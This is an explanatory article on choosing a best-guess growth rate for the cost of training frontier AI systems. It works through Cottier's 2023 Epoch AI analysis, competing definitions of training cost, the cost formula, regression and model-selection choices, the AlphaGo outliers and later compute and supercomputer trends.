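# Choosing a best-guess growth rate for the cost of training frontier AI systems

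## The question and the units it is asked in

Developers build AI systems by training them. A chatbot, for example, relies on a model, a very large collection of numbers that computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model does its task well. A training run is this process from start to finish. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that training a large language model has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns in an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a useful assistant.

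Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the computing to train GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, cost about $200,000, and that the most advanced models later cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who forecasts AI has to decide how fast costs will keep growing, and many choose a single yearly rate. Ben Cottier worked through this choice step by step in an appendix to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023).

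### Three terms

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation a second, they would need about two billion years to do that many. FLOP is a total, while FLOP per second is the speed of a chip.

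A developer trains many models before producing a finished one. Most published estimates cover only the final training run, which produces the finished model. In *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues use "training compute" for the computation in that run only, and Cottier counts dollars the same way. He leaves out experiments, failed runs, data preparation, salaries and the computing that customers use once the model is in service. Together, these costs are large. According to a November 2026 analysis by Josh You, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. That figure covers all of the company's computing, so it isn't comparable to the cost of one final run.

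Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra defined it as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra wrote the influential 2020 "biological anchors" forecast while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, focuses more specifically on systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

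Cotra's definition doesn't specify what form the technology takes, which makes its cost hard to estimate. She therefore assumes a single trained model, general enough that many copies of it would together transform the economy. She accepts that the transformation could come earlier than this assumption implies, if several specialised models are enough, or later, if a shortage of training data causes delays after the computing has become affordable. A forecast of "the cost of the final training run of a transformative system" makes the same assumption and has the same weaknesses.

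### Orders of magnitude, multipliers and doubling times

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Growth of g OOMs a year multiplies cost by 10^g each year, so the conversions are:

- yearly multiplier = 10^g
- g = log10(yearly multiplier)
- doubling time in years = log10(2) / g, or about 0.301 / g

The table applies these to a run that costs $100 million today, ignoring inflation.

| OOMs a year | Yearly multiplier | Doubling time | Cost after ten years | Years until the cost is $100 billion |
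|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26x | 3 years | $1 billion | 30 |
| 0.2 | 1.58x | 18 months | $10 billion | 15 |
| 0.3 | 2.0x | 12 months | $100 billion | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.5x | 9 months | $1 trillion | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 7 months | $10 trillion | 6 |
| 1.0 | 10x | 3.6 months | $1 million trillion | 3 |

Each extra 0.1 in the growth rate makes the run ten times as expensive after a decade, so rounding matters more than usual. A rate of "0.2", given to one significant figure, could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25. After ten years, the run would cost about $3 billion at the low end of that range and about $32 billion at the high end.

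The growth rates in the lower rows soon lead to economically implausible costs. The gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States was about $23 trillion in 2021. After ten years of growth at 0.5, a single training run would cost more than 40% of that GDP, and after ten years at 1.0, it would cost about 40,000 times that GDP. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected costs using a growth rate of about 1.0, but Cottier reports that they did so to argue that recent growth could not last.

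Forecasters like to express growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs) because they can combine rates by adding and subtracting instead of multiplying and dividing. If spending grows by 0.2 OOMs a year and each dollar buys 0.17 OOMs more computing each year, the computing used in the largest run grows by 0.37 OOMs a year.

### Why forecasters want a single rate

Many forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive compare the computing needed to train such a system with the computing that somebody could afford. Cotra told Filan that she uses the date when the two meet as a stand-in for the date of transformative AI. In its summary of her method, Epoch AI names three trends that bring that date closer: better algorithms, cheaper computing and a greater willingness to spend. The growth rate of training cost measures the last of these.

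A rough calculation shows that the assumed growth rate can change a forecast by years. Cotra's estimates for training a model about as large as the human brain range from roughly 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The low end is about 20,000 times the training compute of Grok 4, a gap of 4.3 OOMs. If chip performance per dollar improves by 0.17 OOMs a year and algorithms stand still, developers would close that gap in a little over six years with spending growth of 0.5 OOMs a year, and in nearly twelve with growth of 0.2. Better algorithms would shorten both times. Cotra's uncertainty about the requirement is far larger than this gap, since her overall range spans about 22 OOMs.

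Later models kept growth in computing as an input and added others. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, for example, also accounts for AI that speeds up AI research. Its original forecast for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever a human can, was 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), computing and algorithms both advanced faster than Davidson expected, and the same model with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The revision reflects both changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of spending, but it shows that correcting growth inputs that were too low can move a forecast years earlier.

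The growth rate matters more if progress in algorithms depends on investment in compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that it does. On that assumption, the slowdown in OpenAI's own compute projection adds seven years to the time until AI can complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. The assumption also rules out runaway improvement in software alone. The AI Futures model allows for it, and in most of that model's simulations, most of the progress comes from software. If that view is more plausible, it matters less whether training costs grow at 0.2 or 0.4.

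Another use of the rate is to work out who will be able to pay for training. Cottier gives this as a reason to study dollars as well as FLOP, because a dollar cost shows which developers could afford to train a transformative system, and so who might do it first. A few very large companies and a number of governments could afford a $10 billion run, but perhaps nobody could afford a $1 trillion one. The rate is also useful for regulation, since some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Epoch AI projects how many models will pass such thresholds by 2030, using investment in the largest training run as one of three inputs to its scenarios.

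A single growth rate is easy to apply carelessly. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that frontier companies' investment in computing had tripled every year on average, and suggests that trillion-dollar training runs might follow by the end of the decade if trends continue. Tripling for six years multiplies a cost by 729, so a run would have had to cost about $1.4 billion in 2024 to reach $1 trillion in 2030. The same paper puts estimates for 2024 in the hundreds of millions. Starting from $300 million, the same rate leads to about $220 billion, which is still a remarkable sum but has different implications for who could pay it.

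### What Cottier asked

Cottier asked which constant growth rate "would result in the most accurate prediction" of what the final training run of a transformative machine-learning system will cost. He assumed, as Cotra had, that training costs grow at this rate until they reach a limit set by the size of the world economy.

Every part of that wording matters. Suppose that the most expensive run today costs C0, and that T years from now somebody trains a transformative system at a cost of C1, before spending has reached the limit. The constant rate that would have predicted C1 exactly is

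g = log10(C1 / C0) / T

which is simply the average growth in OOMs a year over the whole period. The path in between can be as uneven as it likes. If costs grew by 0.5 OOMs a year for four years and then by 0.1 for eleven, they would rise by 3.1 OOMs in 15 years, and the right answer would be about 0.2. But if transformative AI arrived at the end of the fourth year, the right answer would be 0.5. So the best rate depends partly on when transformative AI arrives, which is the very thing that many people want the rate for. A forecaster who expects it soon should give more weight to current growth than one who expects it in 2050.

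This question is about future growth. Cottier found that training costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year between 2009 and 2022, which is a measurement of the past, though an uncertain one. Using it as a forecast assumes that the future will be like the past, and he warns readers to be careful about that assumption. At that rate, the cost of a $100 million training run would grow to exceed the 2021 GDP of the United States in about 11 years.

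Cottier's long-run figure is an average, and he expected faster growth over some shorter periods. He wrote that growth in the cost of large systems would most likely exceed 0.3 OOMs a year over some period of two to five years before transformative AI. He expected investment to speed up once AI had a demonstrable effect on the economy, for example by automating 1% of existing jobs. The long-run figure would therefore be a poor guide to competitors' spending for a company planning a data centre for 2028. A few years of fast growth also do not refute the figure on their own, although later growth would then have to be slower for the average to hold.

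Growth in cost is probably most often confused with growth in FLOP, because both rise quickly and writers quote both in OOMs. The two rates differ by the growth in compute per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 version) gives growth of 5x a year (0.7 OOMs) for the training compute of frontier language models and 1.49x (0.17 OOMs) for chip performance per dollar. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.53 OOMs, or about 3.4x a year, which is close to the 3.5x the same page gives for growth in training costs. The close match is partly luck, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023, but the relation holds in general. A reader who mistook the 5x for growth in cost would overstate the cost of a training run ten years ahead by a factor of about 35.

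### The 2023 answer in numbers

Cottier measured growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year across all the notable systems in his data, and 0.2 across only the systems that used an unusually large amount of computing for their time. He combined the two to get 0.39. He then lowered that to 0.3 based on his own judgement of the evidence, and to 0.2, his final answer, by deferring further to Cotra. For a run that costs $100 million today, the predicted cost in ten years is about $8 trillion at 0.49 OOMs a year and $10 billion at 0.2.

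## What counts as the cost of a training run

A prediction that starts from a $100 million run depends on what the $100 million pays for. Careful estimates for one model can differ by a factor of 20 because they measure different things. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million and that the hardware for it cost $800 million to buy.

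### Four costs of the same run

The $40 million is an amortised cost. Amortising spreads the price of a purchase over its useful life, so a training run is charged only for the value the hardware loses during the run. Suppose a developer starts a 100-day run on year-old chips. The 2024 paper assumes that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. At that rate, the chips are worth 72% of their purchase price when the run starts and lose about 8% of that value by the end. The run is therefore charged roughly 6% of the purchase price, and the developer still has a cluster that can train other models or serve customers.

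Many developers rent computers by the hour from a cloud provider. For them, the cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) times the rental price per chip-hour. Development cost also includes experiments, failed runs and the pay of researchers and engineers.

| Cost | What it pays for | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | Hardware value lost during the final run, plus electricity | $40 million |
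| Cloud cost | The same chip-hours at rental prices | On average, about twice the amortised cost |
| Purchase price | The whole cluster | $800 million |
| Development cost | Computing for experiments and the final run, plus research staff | Roughly $140–190 million |

The last figure is a rough inference. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development was $90 million, and that hardware made up 47% to 64% of development cost for the four models they studied.

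A forecast of willingness to spend, in Cotra's sense, should be based on the amortised cost of the final run, or the rental bill if the developer rents. Her method converts dollars into FLOP and compares the result with the FLOP that one final run requires, so the dollar figure should cover only those FLOP. The purchase price of the hardware is instead useful for judging who could raise enough capital to enter the field.

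Any assumed limit on spending has to use the same definition of cost. Cottier's 2023 report for Epoch AI follows Cotra in taking 1% of US GDP, or $233 billion, as the limit for one run. At GPT-4's ratio of 20 to 1 between hardware purchase price and amortised cost, a run with an amortised cost of $233 billion would need about $4.7 trillion of hardware. If a forecaster applied the limit to the purchase price instead, spending would reach it after 1.3 fewer OOMs of growth, or six and a half years sooner at 0.2 OOMs per year.

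### The 2023 formula

Cottier seldom knew how many chips a developer had used, or for how long. Estimates of training compute were easier to find, so he worked from those:

cost = C / (P × u × L)

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- P is price-performance, the chip's peak speed divided by its price, in FLOP per second per dollar.
- u is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach during training.
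- L is the hardware's lifetime in seconds, meaning how long the developer uses a chip before replacing it.

The denominator is the number of FLOP that a dollar of hardware delivers over its life. Cottier set utilisation at 35%, midway between the values earlier Epoch AI work recommended for large language models (30%) and for other systems (40%). He set the lifetime at two years, as Cotra had. He thought utilisation could be anywhere from 10% to 60% and the lifetime from one to four years.

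The formula covers chips only. Cottier left out electricity because it seemed to matter less. Training GPT-3 used about 1,287 megawatt-hours, which would have cost around $167,000 at average US prices. He also left out the switches and cables that connect the chips.

Cottier estimated the remaining quantity, price-performance, in two ways. Method 1 uses a trend line fitted to 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. Price-performance on that line doubles about every 2.5 years, and he used the value on each system's publication date. This works for all 124 systems in his data, but it requires assuming that every developer trained on an average GPU bought on publication day.

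Method 2 is based on the price and peak speed of the GPU that the developer used. It is more realistic but covers far fewer systems. Only 78 of the 124 publications named the hardware their system ran on, and 48 of those 78 systems ran on GPUs from Nvidia, the main supplier. Most of the others ran on Google's chips, called TPUs, which had no public sale price.

Method 2 gives costs about twice as high as Method 1 on average. The trend line includes consumer graphics cards, but large developers mostly buy data-centre GPUs, which delivered about 40% of the speed per dollar that the line predicts. Cottier thinks this is most likely because Nvidia charges a large premium for them.

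### GPT-3 at three prices

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP to train. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 112 trillion FLOP per second. Cottier priced a V100 at about $9,030, or $0.52 an hour when spread over two years. At 35% utilisation, the run needs about 2.2 million GPU-hours and costs $1.1 million.

Method 1 gives $0.7 million for the same run, which implies an average GPU with about 20 billion FLOP per second per dollar, compared with 12 billion for the V100.

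The best-known estimate is much higher. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post for the cloud provider Lambda, arrived at $4.6 million.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Average GPU | V100 | V100 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 35% | 25% |
| Price per GPU-hour | Not used | $0.52 | $1.50 |
| GPU-years needed | Not used | 254 | 355 |
| Cost | $0.7 million | $1.1 million | $4.6 million |

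Lower utilisation makes the run 1.4 times longer, and the rental price is 2.9 times higher. Together, these make the total about four times as large, which accounts for the whole gap between $1.1 million and $4.6 million.

Li was closer to the truth on utilisation. A later paper with figures from OpenAI reported that the chips reached about 25 trillion FLOP per second, which is 22% of the peak speed used here. Using that speed in Method 2 raises its answer to $1.8 million.

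The right hourly price is harder to settle. Cottier treated $1.50 as an on-demand price, the rate for customers who make no commitment, and argued that large developers would pay less than half of on-demand rates. But Li describes $1.50 as the lowest three-year reserved price available, so it may already include some of that discount. The rest of the gap comes from costs that Method 2 omits, including electricity, servers and the provider's profit.

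Cottier also listed every error he could think of in Method 2. Bulk discounts and falling chip prices lowered true costs to perhaps 46% of his estimates, while cloud providers' profits, electricity and networking doubled them. To his surprise, these errors roughly cancelled out. Other people's estimates were so much higher that he still doubled his figures for his final view, which would put GPT-3 at about $2.2 million.

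### The 2024 cost model

A year later, Cottier and colleagues replaced the simple formula with three approaches.

Their preferred one builds up the amortised cost from its parts. They start with the price of a chip and multiply it by 1.64 for the rest of the server, then by 1.23 for the network between servers. They reduce this value at 0.14 OOMs a year until training begins, and charge the run for what the hardware loses after that:

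amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The older and newer methods are closer than they look. The older one spread the price of the bare chip over two years, so a year of use cost 50% of that price. The newer one charges the share of its value that a chip loses per year of training, about 32% (0.14 × ln 10), plus electricity. It applies that share to a price twice as large, so a year on new hardware costs about 65% of the bare chip's price.

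The second approach multiplies chip-hours by cloud rental prices. By default it uses the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes the researchers requested suggested that large customers can negotiate prices well below list. Epoch AI later used the same approach for GPT-4.5, with ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cost is $130 million using the low end of all three ranges and $1.2 billion using the high end, so outsiders can estimate the cost of a single run only roughly.

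The third approach estimates development cost, and the researchers applied it only to GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing in total as the final run alone, with a median of 2.2. They estimated staff costs by taking the list of contributors on each paper, guessing how much of their time each person had given, and multiplying by typical pay in the industry.

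The shares of chips, staff and energy depend on which total they belong to. For the amortised cost of the final run, the average shares were:

- AI chips: 44%
- other server parts: 29%
- networking between servers: 17%
- electricity: 9%

Hardware made up 47% to 64% of development cost, research staff 29% to 49%, and electricity only 2% to 6%. Much of the staff cost is company shares, and without them the staff portion falls to between 19% and 33%. The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high for a typical model, because Google pays less for its own chips than it would for Nvidia's, and the Gemini paper listed 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little.

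Cottier and colleagues could check their estimates against only two models with independently known costs. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million from cloud prices and $0.7 million from amortised hardware. For BLOOM, the final run's share of the budget was about $1.2 million, compared with estimates of $2 million from cloud prices and $0.8 million from amortised hardware. The amortised hardware estimate, which they prefer, was too low in both cases.

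The multiplier for experiments may also be too low for today's companies. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up about 10% to 23% of research computing at three developers. Their denominator is wider because it includes basic research and models that were never released. If the share spent on final runs is shrinking over time, development costs are growing faster than the cost of final runs.

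### From the cost formula to a growth rate

All this disagreement about levels does less damage to the growth rate than one might expect. Taking logarithms of the 2023 formula gives

log10(cost) = log10(C) − log10(P) − log10(u) − log10(L)

The growth rate in OOMs a year is the yearly change in each term, so

cost growth = compute growth − price-performance growth − utilisation growth − lifetime growth

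Anything that stays constant has a growth rate of zero and drops out. If every cost in a dataset is too low by a factor of two, every point on a logarithmic chart sits 0.3 too low, and the line through the points has the same slope. With constant utilisation and lifetime, only a simple identity remains:

cost growth = compute growth − price-performance growth

In these comparisons, the costing method affected the estimated cost more than its growth rate. When Cottier applied Method 1 to the 48 systems from Method 2, the costs halved but their growth rate stayed the same. The cloud approach in the 2024 paper doubled costs on average but only raised their growth rate from 2.4x to 2.5x a year. Changing the depreciation rate to 0.10 or 0.18 orders of magnitude a year changed the average cost by 10% to 15% and had no significant effect on the trend.

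A constant proportional error still changes the forecast in dollars. If costs are twice as high as a forecaster thinks, they reach any limit 1.5 years sooner than forecast at a growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude per year.

### Errors that do not cancel

An error in measured cost that changes from year to year distorts the estimated growth rate. If the error multiplies measured costs by a further factor of m each year, it adds log10(m) to the estimated growth rate in orders of magnitude per year.

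Utilisation is one source of such errors. In an analysis of what drives growth in training compute, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by about 1.1x a year, though it had data for only 22 models. If so, assuming a constant 35% utilisation would overstate cost growth by about 0.04 OOMs a year. Average utilisation could instead fall as developers do more reinforcement learning, for which Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation than for pretraining.

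Doubling the length of a training run on the same cluster roughly doubles its amortised cost but doesn't change the cluster's purchase price, so a forecaster who switches between these definitions of cost can get the growth rate wrong. Epoch AI estimates that frontier language models have trained for about 1.4x longer each year since 2020. That alone would make amortised costs grow about 0.15 OOMs a year faster than purchase prices. This lengthening can't continue for long, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and the trend reaches that length around 2027. Developers who want compute to keep growing at the same pace would then have to expand their clusters faster.

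Lower number precision makes each operation cheaper because chips calculate faster when they store numbers in fewer bits. The V100's peak is 14 trillion FLOP per second with 32-bit numbers and 112 trillion in its fastest mode, which uses 16-bit numbers for much of the work. Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide explains that its compute figures count all operations equally, whatever their precision. A price-performance trend at fixed precision misses the savings from switching to lower precision, so it overstates cost growth. The H800, a more recent Nvidia chip, has a peak speed twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If developers switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gradually over five years, the error would be about 0.06 OOMs a year.

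Changes in chip makers' profit margins can change the measured cost of a training run even when the technology stays the same. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar in late 2025 as Nvidia's GB300. If more training moves to in-house chips, measured costs will grow more slowly even if no chip improves. The effect is visible in the 2024 paper's data, where leaving out TPUs raised the growth rate from 0.38 to 0.47 OOMs a year.

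### Checking the identity

For 2023, the inputs are a compute trend that doubled every 5.6 months, or 0.65 OOMs a year, and price-performance growth of 0.12 OOMs a year. Subtracting the second from the first gives cost growth of 0.53. Cottier's direct fit with Method 1 gave 0.51, and he attributed the small gap to differences in which systems each dataset included. The agreement confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence, because Method 1 calculates every cost from the same two inputs.

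The November 2026 figures from Epoch AI fit as well: 0.70 minus 0.17 is again 0.53, against a stated cost growth of 0.54.

The 0.17 for chips comes from sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold by the total spent on them, after adjusting for inflation and number precision. The result grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Older trends were slower, and the choice among them matters a little:

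| Price-performance trend | Growth (OOMs a year) | Cost growth if compute grows at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 0.12 | 0.58 (3.8x a year) |
| Machine-learning GPUs at 32-bit precision | 0.14 | 0.56 (3.6x) |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 0.17 | 0.53 (3.4x) |

Short periods are much less reliable. Price-performance grew at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and then at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If compute had grown at 0.70 throughout, the identity would give cost growth of about 0.67 in the first period and 0.40 in the second.

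## Which systems are counted, and the growth rates that result

The growth rate of training cost depends heavily on which AI systems a researcher counts. Cottier's 2023 growth rates for all notable systems and for the largest ones differ by about 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, even though he estimated costs the same way for both groups. No choice about how to estimate a run's cost changes the growth rate by nearly that much.

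### Fitting a line to the costs

To measure a growth rate, researchers plot the logarithm of each system's cost against its publication date and find the straight line that fits best:

log10(cost) = a + g × date

Log-linear regression fits the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The line's slope, g, is the growth rate in OOMs per year.

A system changes the slope most when it lies far from the line and near the start or end of the period. Suppose a developer publishes one system a year for five years, and each costs 0.5 OOMs more than the one before, so the slope is 0.5 OOMs per year. If the first system had cost ten times as much, the slope would fall to 0.3. The same change to the last system would raise the slope to 0.7, while changing the middle system would leave it at 0.5.

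Cottier measured the uncertainty in the slope by bootstrapping. He drew 124 systems at random from his 124, allowing repeats, fitted a line to that sample, and repeated the process 1,000 times. His estimate is the average of the 1,000 slopes, and his 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In each round he also multiplied every system's training compute by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, because the compute figures are estimates. Varying the compute this way barely changed the result.

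The bootstrap measures how much the slope depends on chance within a given set of systems, but not whether that set was the right choice.

### The 2023 results

Cottier's systems came from a database of machine learning milestones. To qualify, a system had to advance the state of the art and be notable in another way, such as having more than 1,000 citations or being used in an important product. The database's compilers chose systems from 2020 onwards by judgement, because these were too recent to have collected many citations.

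The table lists all the regressions in his report for Epoch AI. Method 1 estimates the cost of computing from the average trend for graphics chips, and Method 2 estimates it from the chip each developer used.

| Systems | Method | Period | Number of systems | Growth (OOMs a year) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 2009–2022 | 124 | 0.51 | 0.45–0.57 |
| All | 1 | 2009–Aug 2015 | 23 | 0.55 | 0.34–0.75 |
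| All | 1 | Sept 2015–2022 | 101 | 0.44 | 0.27–0.61 |
| All | 1 | Oct 2017–2022 | 83 | 0.58 | 0.35–0.80 |
| All | 2 | 2009–2022 | 48 | 0.44 | 0.34–0.52 |
| All | 2 | 2009–Aug 2015 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.61–1.14 |
| All | 2 | Sept 2015–2022 | 39 | 0.35 | 0.14–0.55 |
| Large-scale | 1 | 2015–2022 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Large-scale | 2 | 2016–2022 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.1–0.4 |

Method 1 gives similar rates for every period, from 0.44 to 0.58. Method 2 is much less stable, giving 0.84 for the earlier period and 0.35 for the later one, with intervals that don't overlap. Cottier put little weight on the 0.84, which comes from only nine systems, and he recommended against using the six-system result at all.

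Costs varied much more after 2015. When Cottier dropped the 23 earliest systems from Method 1, the sample shrank by less than a fifth but the interval became almost three times as wide.

The "0.2" for large-scale systems is also rounded, from a Method 1 slope of about 0.25. Cottier reported only one significant figure because the sample was small.

### Why the largest systems seemed to grow slowly

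The large-scale category comes from *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, which found that from about 2015 a few systems, mostly from large corporations, used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as others of the same year. Compute for these systems doubled about every 10 months, compared with about 6 months for the rest. A 10-month doubling time is 0.36 OOMs a year. Subtracting Cottier's 0.12 for price-performance leaves 0.24 for cost, so his low growth rate for cost comes almost entirely from the slow growth in these systems' compute.

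One cause was a pair of early outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which were Go-playing programs from Google's AI lab DeepMind. An expensive system near the start of a period flattens the trend line, as in the five-system example. Cottier estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million in October 2017, which put it 3.7 OOMs above the trend line for all systems. No system in his data cost more until Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model, four years later. The most expensive system in his data, Google's Minerva, cost about $3.3 million in June 2022, so the record cost grew by only 0.07 OOMs a year between AlphaGo Zero and Minerva.

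Cottier kept the AlphaGo systems because he expected the first transformative systems to be among the most expensive ever trained, and AlphaGo is a precedent for a developer spending far more than its peers. Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its May 2024 study of training compute. It argued that they are unusual examples of machine learning, because most of their computing went into simulating games to generate training data. Training compute for the largest models grew 4.2x a year after 2018 without the two systems and 3.3x with them, a difference of about 0.1 OOMs a year.

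AlphaGo Zero's position also depends on what counts as training. Cottier's cost estimate implies about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A later Epoch AI table of training costs lists 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 500 times less, probably because it leaves out the compute used to simulate games. The table still lists a cost of $600,000, higher than for any other model before December 2019, so AlphaGo Zero is an outlier in cost even if it isn't one in compute.

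The other cause was the selection rule. The 2022 rule counted a model as large-scale if the log of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time. In 2024, Epoch AI compared this rule with a simpler one, which counted models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out. On the same data, from 2010 to May 2024, compute grew 3.7x a year under the old rule and 5.3x under the simpler one, a gap of 0.16 OOMs a year. Cottier and colleagues found the same problem when they tested a similar rule on costs. Selecting models by their distance from the trend left out many early ones and made the trend line flatter than the other rules did.

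Cottier pointed out that the two 2023 rates could not both last, because the cost of the average system would eventually overtake that of the largest systems, which is impossible. On his fitted lines, an average system cost about $80,000 in mid-2022 and a large-scale one about $1 million. At growth rates of 0.51 and 0.25 orders of magnitude per year, the lines would cross in late 2026, so costs had to grow either faster for the largest systems or more slowly for the rest.

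In the 2024 data, compute grew 4.1x a year for all notable models from 2010 to May 2024, and 4.2x a year for the largest ones after 2018. This suggests that compute growth for the largest systems either sped up or was never as slow as it had seemed. On this evidence, the 0.2 estimate mostly reflected the AlphaGo systems and the selection rule, and was a poor guide to later growth. Cottier had thought that the outliers added uncertainty but didn't undercut his conclusion that spending on the largest systems was growing more slowly.

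### Ranking models by compute

Cottier and colleagues used the top-ten rule in their 2024 cost paper. They started with 796 notable models and kept the 276 that appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had compute estimates. Of these, 41 ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models when they came out and had enough data for a cost estimate. The cost of training these models grew 2.4x a year, or 0.38 OOMs, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x.

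Excluding models trained on Google's TPU chips leaves 22 models and raises growth to 0.47 OOMs a year. That is about 2.95x a year, which the paper rounds to 2.9x in one place and 3.0x in another. The line also fits better, with publication date accounting for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, compared with 58% when TPUs are included.

Both figures can be useful. A forecast of what any developer will pay should include Google and its cheaper in-house chips, called TPUs. But the researchers had to estimate what TPUs cost, and a TPU-based estimate could be wrong by a factor of five. The higher rate is more relevant to a developer that buys its chips from Nvidia.

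The top-ten rule also has a practical advantage over a rule that compares each model with the average, because its result doesn't change whenever researchers add more small models to the database. The ranking changes only if a large model is missing. The researchers found similar growth in cost using the top 3, 5 or 20 models, so the choice of ten matters little.

Epoch AI's 2024 compute study shows how much the choice of models can matter:

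| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Compute growth a year | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 0.61 |
| Top ten at release | from 2010 | 5.3x | 0.72 |
| Top ten at release, without the two AlphaGo systems | from 2018 | 4.2x | 0.62 |
| All notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 0.98 |
| Top ten language models at release | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 0.70 |
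| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 0.72 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 0.69 |
| Meta's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 0.85 |

A later version of the database, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, put growth for all notable models since 2010 at 4.4x a year as of September 2025.

The 9.5x growth rate for language models mostly reflects a one-off catch-up. Early language models were small, and developers enlarged them quickly until, around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, they were as big as the largest AI systems of any kind. After that, their compute grew about 5x a year. Extrapolating the 9.5x rate would mean assuming that the catch-up could continue indefinitely.

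The top-ten models probably also had a period of catch-up growth before 2018. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to early deep-learning experiments using much less computing power than was available, which let developers scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters.

The same study tests how well these rates predict later training runs. Among models released before June 2020, training compute grew 3.2x a year for all notable models and 6.9x a year for the top ten. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the slower rate predicts a largest run of about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023, and the faster one about 2.7 × 10^26. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The prediction based on all notable models was therefore too low by a factor of nearly three, and the one based on the top ten was too high by a factor of more than five. This is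 only one test, but it shows that the group closest to the frontier doesn't always give the better forecast.

### The cost of the machines

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measures growth in the cost of computers instead of training runs, using data on about 500 large AI computing systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. Among the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened, the purchase cost of the hardware grew 1.9x a year (0.28 OOMs, with a 90% interval of 1.8x to 2.1x).

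They give two reasons why this is slower than the 2.4x for training runs. Training runs have become about 1.4x longer each year, which raises amortised costs but not purchase prices. They also say that spending on research staff, which isn't part of a machine's price, makes up a growing share of development costs.

The first reason is enough to explain the gap, since 1.9 × 1.4 is about 2.7. The second can't explain it, because the 2.4x figure covers only hardware and electricity for the final training run.

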